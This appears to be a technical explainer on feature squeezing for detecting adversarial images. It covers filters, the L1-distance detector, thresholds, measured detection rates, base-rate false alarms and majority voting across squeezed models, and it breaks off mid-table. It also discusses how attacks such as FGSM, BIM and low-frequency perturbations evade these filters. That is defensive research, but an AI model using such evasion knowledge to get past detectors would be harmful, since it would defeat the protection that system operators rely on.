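The 2×2 median did much worse on MNIST, recovering 39% and 36% against CW0. The attack altered 5% to 6% of the pixels there, against about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% to 0.5% on ImageNet. Altered pixels are harder to filter out when they are adjacent, and a white pixel added beside a pen stroke also has bright neighbours in the original digit. The 2×2 filter keeps a bright value whenever two bright pixels fall in its window, so it misses many of these changes. Bright pixels must fill five of the nine places in the window to survive the 3×3 median, which recovered 67% and 59%.

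The share of altered pixels does not fully explain how well median filtering works. JSMA altered 8% to 10% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, yet the 2×2 median still recovered 84% and 76% of the images. The classifier had assigned the wrong labels with only about 40% confidence, so a partial repair may have been enough to restore the correct ones.

These figures are for attackers who do not know about the filter. *Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that attackers who do know can get past median smoothing used alone.

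### Why no filter suits every attack

On MNIST, the 3×3 median recovered more images from L0 attacks than the 1-bit filter did, but the 1-bit filter did better against every L∞ and L2 attack. The 3×3 median beat the 2×2 median overall only because of the L0 attacks. On the other six attacks, the 3×3 median averaged 44% and the 2×2 median 48%. On ImageNet, the best blurring filter also varied by attack. The 3×3 median was ahead on FGSM and BIM, the 2×2 median on CW0, and non-local means on CW2. But with 100 images per attack, leads of a few points could be chance.

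The table compares the filters on three simple perturbations of an evenly grey area. It shows the change that remains after filtering, using the Gaussian weights from the worked example and the simple form of non-local means at 11-3-4.

| Perturbation, in grey levels | 2×2 median | 3×3 median | 3×3 mean | 3×3 Gaussian | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel raised by 154 | none | none | 17 in each of nine pixels | 39 at the centre, 19 and 10 around it | 154 in one pixel |
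| checkerboard of +4 and −4 | +4 everywhere | unchanged | +0.4 and −0.4 | none | +3.9 and −3.9 |
| whole area raised by 4 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The 3×3 median leaves the checkerboard intact because the centre and four corners of every window have the same value and make up a majority of its nine pixels. The Gaussian filter cancels the pattern exactly because the centre and corners together have the same total weight as the other four pixels. Non-local means averages matching copies of the pattern, which reproduces it.

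Real L∞ perturbations are less regular, so non-local means works better on them. If each pixel randomly moves up or down by 3 levels, two patches in a grey area differ by 6 levels at about half of their pixels. That gives d² = 18 and a weight of 0.32, so dozens of patches contribute to the average and their changes largely cancel. CW∞ changed CIFAR-10 pixels by about 3 levels at most, and non-local means recovered 80% and 84% of those images.

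None of the filters removes a change that is the same over a whole region, because every pixel they draw on carries the same change. A perturbation that varies slowly across the image passes through almost as easily. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the attacker's search to such smooth patterns. They found that a space with 1/64 as many dimensions as the full image space still contained adversarial perturbations close to the smallest possible. They list feature squeezing among the defences that such attacks may bypass.

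However, smooth changes are easier for people to see. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), they are fairly visible when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a fine pattern that a blur removes and a smooth one that a person could notice.

*Checkerboard* (2026) provides related evidence from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it to trigger a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a moderate Gaussian blur almost completely disabled a fine checkerboard trigger, but a coarser one still worked in most cases. Adversarial examples don't depend on planted training data, so this result only supports the general point that blurring disrupts fine patterns more than coarse ones.

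### Detail lost from unaltered images

A filter that removes an attacker's speck also removes a speck that belongs to the picture, such as the eye of a distant bird. This does more damage to small images. A detail one pixel wide in a 32×32 image would be seven pixels wide in a 224×224 image of the same scene, where a 3×3 median filter would barely change it.

The accuracy lost to blurring depends on more than image size. MNIST has the smallest images of the three datasets, but accuracy fell least there, because pen strokes are mostly wider than a pixel and the ten digits differ in their overall shape. ImageNet photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, yet the 2×2 median filter reduced accuracy by roughly 6% of its original value on both. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and the classifier probably needs fine texture to tell some of them apart.

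Other tests differ on whether median filters lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry that placed a median filter in front of a group of adversarially trained networks and reports no loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet-type images. The entrant suggests that many ImageNet photographs may already have been median-filtered. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) tested a median filter against its own sparse attack on another ImageNet classifier. The filter undid many of the attacks but lowered accuracy on the original images.

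The damage was far greater in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026). They filtered 500 images that EfficientNetB0, a compact network for small devices, had labelled correctly. The network then mislabelled 20.6% of the images after a 3×3 median filter and 44.8% after a 5×5 one. With Gaussian blur, it mislabelled 8.2% at a standard deviation of half a pixel and 36.8% at two pixels. The network's built-in input rescaling interfered with the study's image-quality measurements, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a standard set-up, but a steep rise in errors with filter size is still to be expected.

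Gaussian blur reduced accuracy much less in *MissClick* (2026), which attacked two models that locate the right place to click in a screenshot. On unaltered screenshots, a 3×3 blur lowered one model's accuracy from 84.20% to 80.82%, but the other's only from 88.29% to 87.66%. The accuracy lost to a given blur therefore has to be measured on the model it is meant to protect.

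## Comparing the predictions: the score, the threshold and the joint detector

Xu and colleagues avoid most of the accuracy loss from blurring because their detector keeps the label predicted for the original image unless it raises an alarm. Blurring away a detail does harm only if it changes the prediction enough for the system to reject the image.

### The procedure

The detector processes each incoming image *x* in five steps.

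1. Run the classifier on *x* and store the prediction vector p(x).
2. Apply each squeezer s₁, …, sₙ to *x* and run the same classifier on each squeezed copy.
3. For each copy, subtract its prediction vector from p(x) class by class and add up the absolute differences. This sum is the L1 distance between the two predictions.
4. Keep the largest of these distances as the score.
5. Reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold *T*. Otherwise return the label of the original image.

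As formulas, with *k* running over the classes:

dᵢ = Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(sᵢ(x))|, score(x) = max(d₁, …, dₙ).

The L1 distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. Each prediction's probabilities sum to 1, so the total gained by some classes equals the total lost by others, and the distance counts both. Half the distance is therefore the share of probability that has moved between classes.

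A classifier with three classes and a detector with two squeezers might give these predictions:

| Input | Class A | Class B | Class C | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original image | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | – |
| first squeezed copy | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10 |
| second squeezed copy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50 |

The score of 1.50 is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector flags the image. It does not determine whether A or B is correct. An attacker may have altered an image of A so that the model predicts B, and the second squeezer may have undone the change. Or the image may be an unaltered B that the model misclassifies as A after squeezing.

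Comparing whole vectors gives more information than comparing labels. If the original prediction is (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) and the copy's is (0.47, 0.48, 0.05), the label changes but the distance is only 0.02, so a system that compared labels would flag an input whose prediction barely changed. Conversely, with ten classes, the highest probability may fall from 0.98 to 0.40 without changing the label, even though the distance is at least 1.16.

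### Setting the threshold from unaltered images

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only unaltered images. They run the detector on these images, sort the scores and choose a threshold that no more than 5% of the scores exceed. With 1,000 images, the 51st-highest score would work, because at most 50 scores can exceed it.

In 2017 they had chosen the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on an equal mix of adversarial and unaltered images. With this rule, a detector in their 2017 note that used only the 2×2 median reached 87.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and flagged 95.27% of the adversarial images, but it also flagged 20.27% of the unaltered ones. They attributed these false alarms to the classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of the first 1,000 unaltered images correctly and gave unstable predictions for many of them. For the 2018 paper they used a better classifier and also changed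 how they chose the threshold. They argue that most images in real use are unaltered, so a detector with high accuracy but many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks.

A threshold set from unaltered images doesn't depend on which attacks the defender has seen. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same rule for a detector that counts suspicious features inside a model for images and text, with an example target of 2% for the false positive rate. According to the paper, the rule ensures that the rate stays at or below the target, but this is certain only for the images used to set the threshold. On new images the rate can be higher, as on ImageNet in 2018, where it reached 8.33%.

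The best joint detectors have thresholds about 400 times higher for photographs than for digits. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so squeezing moved no more than about 0.15 percentage points of probability between classes in at least 95% of the unaltered digits used to set it. The classifier is nearly certain of most digits, with a mean confidence of 99.39%, and neither squeezer changes its predictions much, so even a slight disagreement is suspicious.

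On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.1402, so the detector rejects an image only if squeezing shifts more than 57% of the predicted probability between classes. On ImageNet the threshold is 1.2128, or 61%. Thresholds this high mean that squeezing changes the predicted label of about one unaltered image in twenty. The 2×2 median filter alone lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.55 percentage points, so it must change the label of at least that share of images. Since 5% of unaltered images score above the threshold, it probably lies among the scores of the images whose labels change.

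A squeezer that removes too much detail makes a poor detector. On CIFAR-10, the 1-bit filter makes the classifier switch from near certainty in one class to near certainty in another on about one unaltered image in twenty, so the detector needs a threshold of 1.9997. The highest possible score is 2, which leaves adversarial images almost no room to score above the threshold, and the detector caught only 1.3% of them.

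Later researchers do not always keep the 5% target. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses feature squeezing as a baseline, with a 2×2 median filter as the only squeezer and a threshold set to give a 20% false positive rate, so its detection rates for feature squeezing are not comparable with those from 2018.

### Why the largest distance counts

Each squeezer misses some attacks that another catches. On MNIST, the 1-bit filter alone detected only 56% of the CW0 images, and the 2×2 median filter alone detected only 28% of the BIM images. A defender usually doesn't know which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues flag an image if any one squeezer changes the prediction by a large amount. This means only one squeezer has to undo the perturbation for the attack to be detected.

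*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) describes such detectors in a general form, in which a function combines the distances for all the transformations and the detector compares the result with the threshold. The function can also be an average, which the paper recommends taking over many transformations if they are random. In the worked example, the average distance is 0.80, which is below 1.1402. An averaging detector would have its own, lower threshold, but averaging would still roughly halve the second copy's large distance because the first copy hardly differs from the original. Majority voting is a separate rule that combines labels instead of distances.

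The 2017 version of the paper also compared the predictions for the squeezed copies with each other. It used one rounded and one blurred copy, and the score was the largest distance between any two of the three predictions, counting the original's. In the worked example, the copies' predictions are 1.40 apart, so the score would still be 1.50. The extra comparison changes the score only when the copies shift the prediction in different directions, and at most doubles it. On a mix of 1,000 unaltered digits, 1,000 FGSM images and 1,000 JSMA images, this detector flagged 99.50% of the attacked images and 1.40% of the unaltered ones. The 2018 paper uses only the distances from the original's prediction.

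Taking the maximum also combines the false alarms of all the squeezers. An unaltered image that loses an important detail when blurred triggers a false alarm even if the model's predictions for the rounded copy and the original match. If three squeezers each cause false alarms on 5% of the images, together they cause them on between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

The defender has to raise the threshold to bring the total back to 5%. Xu and colleagues use a single threshold for all squeezers. It must be at least as high as the highest threshold any squeezer needs alone, because the largest distance is never smaller than any single squeezer's distance.

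| Dataset | Detector | Threshold | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit | 0.0005 | 90.3 |
| MNIST | 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 86.8 |
| MNIST | both | 0.0029 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit | 0.3301 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 1.1296 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | non-local means (13-3-2) | 0.2910 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | all three | 1.1402 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit | 0.3528 | 60.6 |
| ImageNet | 2×2 median | 1.1472 | 81.6 |
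| ImageNet | non-local means (11-3-4) | 1.0387 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet | all three | 1.2128 | 85.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the median filter largely determines the threshold for all three squeezers. The 5-bit filter alone flags an image when the distance exceeds 0.33, but in the joint detector the distance must exceed 1.14, so the other two filters add very little. The published percentages correspond to 459 of 543 successful adversarial examples detected by the joint detector and 454 by the median filter alone. On ImageNet, the figures are 373 and 354 of 434. The joint detector gains most on MNIST, where it caught 424 of 432 and the 1-bit filter alone caught 390. All 34 additional images came from the CW0 attacks.

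The single threshold probably also explains why the best combination on ImageNet uses rounding to 5 bits, even though rounding to 3 bits detected more of the attacks on its own (75.1% against 60.6%). The 3-bit filter needs a threshold of 1.4417, and including it would have raised the joint threshold to at least that value.

Xu and colleagues expected a separate threshold for each squeezer to work better, but left this to future work. For instance, a defender could allow each of three squeezers a false positive rate of 1.67%. Their combined rate on the images used to set the thresholds would then be at most 5%, and the 5-bit filter could raise an alarm at a much smaller distance than the median filter.

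### Detection rates in 2018

For the detection tests, Xu and colleagues combined the attacked images from their filter experiments with an equal number of unaltered images. They used half of this collection to set the threshold and the other half to measure the results. The attacker was static in all these tests.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | 1-bit, 2×2 median | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) |
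| Detection rate, successful attacks (%) | 98.15 | 84.53 | 85.94 |
| Detection rate, failed attacks (%) | 20.00 | 22.22 | 25.00 |
| False positive rate (%) | 3.98 | 4.93 | 8.33 |
| ROC-AUC (%) | 99.44 | 95.74 | 94.24 |

ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful adversarial example has a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered image, so 50% is no better than guessing. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports ROC-AUCs of 66.5% and 56.0% for feature squeezing against two attacks on models that process images and text. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 6.4% of the examples from one attack and 2.4% from the other, which is about as good as flagging 5% of images at random.

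The false positive rate on ImageNet is 8.33%, well above the 5% target. Slides by Xu and colleagues describe an equal mix of attacked and unaltered images, which would leave about 450 unaltered photographs to set the threshold and about 450 to test it. With samples of that size, chance alone would usually move the measured rate no more than about three points from the target, slightly less than the gap here. Xu and colleagues describe all three rates as near 5%.

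The detection rates are probably also a little optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that detected the most adversarial examples across all attacks. The choice of squeezers therefore depends on the attacks, although the threshold does not. In their review, Wiyatno and colleagues see no strong motivation for the choice of squeezers and call for more research into which work best.

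The next table compares each joint detector's detection rates, by attack, with those of the best single squeezer for that dataset. In each pair, the first figure is for the next-class target and the second is for the least likely class. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | MNIST, 1-bit | MNIST, joint | CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | CIFAR-10, joint | ImageNet, 2×2 median | ImageNet, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
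| FGSM (L∞) | 100 | 100 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM (L∞) | 97.9 | 97.9 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 64.4 |
| CW∞ (L∞) | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 98.1, 100 | 98.1, 100 | 95.8, 100 | 97.9, 100 |
| DeepFool (L2) | – | – | 71.7 | 77.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| CW2 (L2) | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97.9, 100 | 100, 100 | 89.4, 100 | 91.5, 100 |
| CW0 (L0) | 55.6, 56.3 | 91.1, 93.8 | 98.1, 100 | 98.1, 100 | 98.2, 100 | 98.2, 100 |
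| JSMA (L0) | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 83.7, 88.5 | 83.7, 88.5 | – | – |

Each figure for a single attack is based on only 26 to 56 images, because half of the 100 attacked images were used to set up the detector and not every attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught 10 of 48 FGSM images (95% confidence interval about 12% to 34%) and 22 of 40 BIM images (about 40% to 69%).

The joint detector can also do worse than a single squeezer chosen for one attack. On ImageNet, 5-bit rounding alone detected 95.7% of the next-class CW2 images, compared with 91.5% for the joint detector. But a defender would have to know the attack in advance to choose that squeezer.

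### FGSM, BIM and other missed attacks

The detection rate on CIFAR-10 varies widely between attacks. It is 84.53% overall, but would be about 94% without FGSM and BIM. These are two of the oldest and fastest attacks in the test, so an attacker could easily choose them.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the size of the changes is the reason, but this again fits FGSM better than BIM. The missed images are alike in that squeezing seldom restores their correct label. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter restores it in only about a quarter of the FGSM images that fooled the classifier, and in about half of the BIM images that did. If the squeezed copy keeps the same wrong label with similar confidence, the distance between the two predictions stays too small for the detector to flag the image. This doesn't explain why the perturbation survives squeezing.

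*KoALA* (2025) tested feature squeezing on another CIFAR-10 classifier and also found low detection of FGSM, with pixel changes of at most 2 steps out of 255. In contrast to the 2018 results, it found low detection of the Carlini and Wagner attack as well.

An adversarial image can also go undetected even though squeezing restores the right label, if the classifier gave the wrong label with low confidence, as it did for JSMA on CIFAR-10. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked image a probability of 0.40 for the wrong class, 0.35 for the right one and 0.25 for the rest combined, and squeezing changes these to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If each of the remaining classes loses probability, the distance between the two predictions is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 1.10. This is below the threshold of 1.1402, so the detector accepts the wrong label. Such cases may account for some of the JSMA images the detector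 missed.

An attack fails if the classifier's answer stays correct or misses the intended target. Xu and colleagues count failed attacks separately, because an alarm on one is useful to the operator. The joint detectors flagged 20% to 25% of the images from failed attacks, three to five times their false positive rates. The CIFAR-10 figure is based on fewer than 30 images, because few of the 1,100 attacks on that dataset failed.

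In the 2017 version, detection of failed attacks looked almost perfect. About a third of the FGSM attacks on MNIST failed, yet a detector using only the 1-bit filter flagged all but 30 of 15,000 attacked images. The 2018 tests, which used a different classifier and more kinds of attack, did not reproduce this result.

### MagNet at equal false positive rates

Detection rates can be compared only at the same false positive rate, because any detector catches more attacks if it is allowed more false alarms. To compare their detector with MagNet, an autoencoder-based defence, Xu and colleagues set up MagNet's detectors as its paper describes and ran them on their own classifiers and attacked images. They then adjusted their own detector's thresholds until the false positive rates matched.

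| Dataset | False positive rate (%) | Feature squeezing, successful attacks (%) | MagNet, successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40 | 78.75 | 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | 61.88 | 50.46 |

MagNet was clearly better on MNIST and feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. Counting failed attacks as well gives the same ranking, with 69.08% against 91.77% on MNIST and 60.87% against 50.36% on CIFAR-10.

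A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also lowers the detection rate. On MNIST, cutting the false positive rate from 3.98% to 0.40% lowered the detection rate by 19 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, cutting it from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered the detection rate by almost 23 points.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The test set contained equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered images, but adversarial images are likely to be rare in practice. If 100,000 images reached the CIFAR-10 detector and 100 of them were successful adversarial examples, it would flag about 85 of those 100. It would also flag 4.93% of the 99,900 unaltered images, or about 4,925. Only 1.7% of the roughly 5,010 alarms would be correct.

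The table repeats the calculation for the other detectors and for the stricter thresholds from the MagNet comparison.

| Detector | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | Correct alarms at one attack in 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15 | 3.98 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, stricter threshold | 78.75 | 0.40 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53 | 4.93 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, stricter threshold | 61.88 | 1.28 | 4.6 |
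| ImageNet | 85.94 | 8.33 | 1.0 |

At its usual threshold, most of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms are correct only if more than 5.5% of the images are adversarial. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would need a false positive rate below about 0.085%, with the same detection rate, for most of its alarms to be correct.

Ignoring this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) shows that even a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones if there is one attack per 100 harmless inputs. In a survey for that paper, 77% of the security-paper authors who responded agreed that the fallacy is frequent in their field. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000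 paper on intrusion detection.

ROC-AUC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it does not show what share of alarms would be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector for a different task with a ROC-AUC of 87.9%. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. This detector also raised more false alarms on difficult harmless cases than on ordinary ones. The image detector might do the same on noisy or badly lit photographs, so a false positive rate measured on standard test images could be too low.

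How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. An operator who bans every client after one alarm would ban mostly honest clients. Waiting for repeated alarms gives better evidence, since at the CIFAR-10 rates 20 unaltered images produce one alarm on average, compared with about 17 for 20 adversarial images. An honest client with a poor camera could still trigger several. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases. It also notes that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm leads to a call-back before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

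### Running cost

Setting up the detector requires only some unaltered images and a threshold. In use, however, each squeezer adds one run of the classifier for every incoming image. The MNIST detector runs the classifier three times per image, and the two colour detectors run it four times. The filters also take time. The runs do not depend on each other, so a system with spare capacity can do them in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce the computation.

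Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need more computation in use than a trained detector. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), which proposes a rival defence based on lowering a chip's supply voltage, also criticises the overhead of multiple squeezers. The undervolting defence nevertheless detected the most attacks when combined with a 2×2 median detector.

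On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected only five fewer of the 543 adversarial images than the joint detector, and it needs two classifier runs per image instead of four. The two additional filters would be worth the extra runs there only against attacks that the median filter fails to undo. Among the eleven attacks tested, they helped noticeably only with DeepFool.

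## Majority voting across squeezed models

Each squeezed model is the unchanged classifier with one filter in front of it. In a majority vote, each model predicts a class, and the system returns the class that more than half of them predict. The vote therefore returns a label, whereas the joint detector can only reject an altered image.

Xu and colleagues do not use majority voting, though they suggested that future work look for better ways to combine squeezers than taking the largest distance. Later authors also treat their method purely as a detector. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, place feature squeezing among the detectors that check whether predictions are consistent. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, list it with defences that detect attacks without correcting the label.

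### Counting the votes

If hᵢ(x) is the label that squeezed model *i* gives to image *x*, and there are *n* squeezed models, the rule is

majority(x) = y if the number of models with hᵢ(x) = y is greater than n/2.

At most one label can meet this condition, and sometimes none does. Two squeezed models tie whenever they disagree, and three models with ten classes may predict three different labels. Wei and Liu count such a result as an error. A defender could also reject the image, which makes the vote a detector too, or fall back on the label of the original image. The fallback is harmless on unaltered images, but on a successful adversarial example it returns the attacker's label.

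Plurality voting returns the label with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half. If five squeezed models predict "stop", "stop", "yield", "speed limit" and "no entry", a majority vote returns no label and a plurality vote returns "stop". Wei and Liu point out that plurality voting is right whenever majority voting is right, and can also be right when majority voting returns no label. However, it sometimes returns a wrong label when a majority vote would return none.

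The defender must also choose whether the unfiltered prediction gets a vote. On a successful adversarial example, this prediction is wrong by definition. If it is added to the votes of three squeezed models, the correct label needs three votes out of four instead of two out of three, so every squeezed model has to be right. Including it helps on unaltered images, where the unfiltered classifier is usually the most accurate. If the system votes only on images that a detector has already flagged, there is little reason to include it.

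Instead of counting labels, the system can average the prediction vectors of the squeezed copies and return the class with the highest average probability. A confident prediction then counts for more than a less confident one, which helps when the wrong predictions have low confidence. Suppose two filters fail, each leaving a probability of 0.43 on the wrong class and 0.30 on the right one, while a third filter works and gives them 0.05 and 0.90. A majority vote returns the wrong class, but averaging returns the right one, because its average is 0.50 and the wrong class's is about 0.30.

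Such cases are plausible for JSMA, which fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier with only about 40% confidence, but CW0 fooled it with about 98%. If two of the three filters fail and each leaves a probability of 0.98 on the wrong class, that class's average is at least 0.65 whatever the third filter does, so averaging fails as well.

### Four rules on the same predictions

The worked example for the joint detector had an original image labelled B and two squeezed copies, one labelled B and the other A. The table adds a third copy and two further cases, and applies four rules to each. The first is the joint detector's rule, with the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402. The second flags an image if any squeezed copy has a different label from the original. The last two, unanimity and majority, count only the squeezed models' predictions, not the original prediction. Unanimity returns a label only if all squeezed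 models agree on it, and majority returns a label only if more than half do.

| Original (A, B, C) | Squeezed copies (A, B, C) | Largest distance | Any change of label | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.50, flag | flag | no label | tie, no label |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | the same two and 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1.50, flag | flag | no label | A |
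| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | three copies, each 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 1.00, accept A | flag | B | B |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | three copies, each 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.16, flag | accept B | B | B |

In the third row, all three squeezed models disagree with the original prediction, so the vote returns the opposite label, but the detector accepts the image because the distance is only 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. If squeezing swaps the probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* between two classes, the distance is 2(2*p* − 1), so this detector flags the swap only if *p* is above about 0.785. In the fourth row, only the detector flags the image, and both voting rules return B.

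The rule that flags any change of label has no threshold, so its false positive rate depends entirely on the filters. If a squeezed copy and the original get different labels, at least one of those labels is wrong. On MNIST, the classifier mislabels 0.57% of the unfiltered digits, 0.67% after 1-bit rounding and 0.72% after the 2×2 median filter. The rule can therefore flag at most 1.96% of unaltered digits, the sum of these three rates, which is about half the false positive rate of the joint detector. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone would raise the false positive rate above 5.5%.

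The rule misses images on which a filter lowers the confidence without changing the label. On MNIST, the detector catches these too because its distance threshold is so low. In its test, it flagged all the CW2 digits that targeted the least likely class, although the 1-bit filter had restored the correct label for only 66% of them and the median filter for 35%.

### When a vote beats a single filter

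Suppose three squeezed models are each right on 80% of attacked images and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one model doesn't change the chance of an error by another. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority vote is right on 89.6% of the images. With five such models, the vote is right on 94.2%. Voting lowers accuracy when the filters are weak. If each model is right on only 40% of the images, a vote of three is right on 35.2%.

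Filters of unequal strength need a stricter test. Take one good filter that is right with probability *p* and add two others that are each right with probability *q*. The vote differs in correctness from the good filter in two situations. It loses an image if the good filter is right and both others are wrong, and gains one if the good filter is wrong and both others are right. With independent errors, it comes out ahead only if (1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)², which is the same as

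q/(1 − q) > √(p/(1 − p)).

For the vote to beat a good filter that is right 88% of the time, *q* must be above about 73%. Two helpers at 70% would lower the accuracy from 88% to 86%.

The filters from 2018 often fail this test. Against the CW0 attack on CIFAR-10 with the next class as target, the classifier was right on 7 of 100 images after 4-bit rounding, 88 after the 2×2 median and 11 after non-local means. A correct majority needs at least two correct votes, so at least one must come from rounding or non-local means. The vote can therefore be right on at most 7 + 11 = 18 images, and would be right on about 15 if the errors were independent. On at least 70 images, the median filter removes the attack but the other two filters outvote it.

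Xu and colleagues did not publish how often the filters failed on the same images, but the same kind of counting still limits what a majority vote's accuracy could have been for every attack in the 2018 tests. The table shows the lowest and highest percentage accuracy possible for a vote of these three filters, and the accuracy if their errors were independent. In each pair, the first figure is for the next-class target and the second is for the least likely class.

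| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median alone | Vote, lowest possible | Vote, highest possible | Vote, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 38 | 0 | 43 | 20 |
| BIM (L∞) | 56 | 16 | 65 | 40 |
| CW∞ (L∞) | 84, 86 | 67, 72 | 100, 100 | 88, 91 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 83 | 66 | 100 | 87 |
| CW2 (L2) | 87, 83 | 78, 78 | 100, 100 | 94, 94 |
| CW0 (L0) | 88, 85 | 3, 3 | 18, 21 | 15, 17 |
| JSMA (L0) | 84, 76 | 28, 14 | 67, 52 | 49, 36 |
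| Average over the eleven attacks | 77.3 | 38.6 | 69.6 | 57.4 |

A vote could help against CW∞, DeepFool and CW2, where all three filters work well. But its highest possible average across the eleven attacks, whatever the pattern of errors, is almost eight points below that of the median filter alone. On ImageNet, where rounding and non-local means do better against CW0, the vote could average as much as 78.8%, compared with 68.1% for the median filter, but it would average only 62.7% if the filters' errors were independent.

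### Specialised filters and shared errors

A majority vote needs more than half of the filters to work against the same attack, whereas taking the largest distance needs only one. In the CW0 case, flagging any change of label would catch at least 88% of the images, since a restored label always differs from the attacker's. A majority vote would return the right label for at most 18% of the images, and a unanimous vote for at most 7%.

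Voting has the advantage of tolerating a single filter that changes the label of an unaltered image. If each of three filters independently did this to 5% of unaltered images, at least one would do so on 14.3% of them, but two or more would on only 0.7%. A defender can have both advantages by using the largest distance to detect attacks and a vote to label the flagged images, but the vote would still fail on most CW0 images.

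After the detector flags an image, the system could instead return the label of the squeezed copy whose prediction differs most from the original's. Xu and colleagues assume that the largest distance identifies the squeezer that works. If so, that squeezer's copy should also have the right label, but they did not test this. The rule would be a poor choice for unflagged images, because on unaltered images the largest distance comes from the most destructive filter.

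Giving the median filter more votes would help against L0 attacks, but the best weights depend on the attack. A defender who knew the attack well enough to set the weights could skip the vote and use the filter that works best against it.

Squeezed models also share a classifier, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog in the unfiltered image, it will probably make the same mistake after rounding and after blurring. More filters of the same kind add votes but little new information. For example, 2×2 and 3×3 median filters often remove the same specks and blur the same details, so they can outvote a rounding filter whenever both lead to the same mistake.

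### Measured ensembles of filters

Wei and Liu tested teams of filters on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same types of classifier as in 2018, and again attacked the first 100 correctly labelled images of each dataset. The attackers were static. One filter, which rotated the image by up to 12 degrees, was new. The targeted attacks aimed for either the least likely class or the "most likely" one, meaning the wrong class that the classifier already rated highest.

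Their defence, XEnsemble, ranks the predictions by their L1 distance from the original prediction, uses confidence to separate predictions with similar distances, and flags the image if the agreement is too weak. This is not a plain majority vote, but in practice the result can be close to one. The paper's example uses a photograph of a horse and other inputs, on which teams of three classifiers vote. In all twelve columns of that example, the published result matches what a majority vote with rejection would give.

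For CIFAR-10 they combined a 2×2 median filter, a 12-degree rotation and non-local means (13-3-4). The next table compares this combination with each squeezer on its own. All figures are percentages. In each pair, the first is for the most likely wrong class and the second is for the least likely.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Median | Rotation | Non-local means | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38 | 33 | 27 | 38 |
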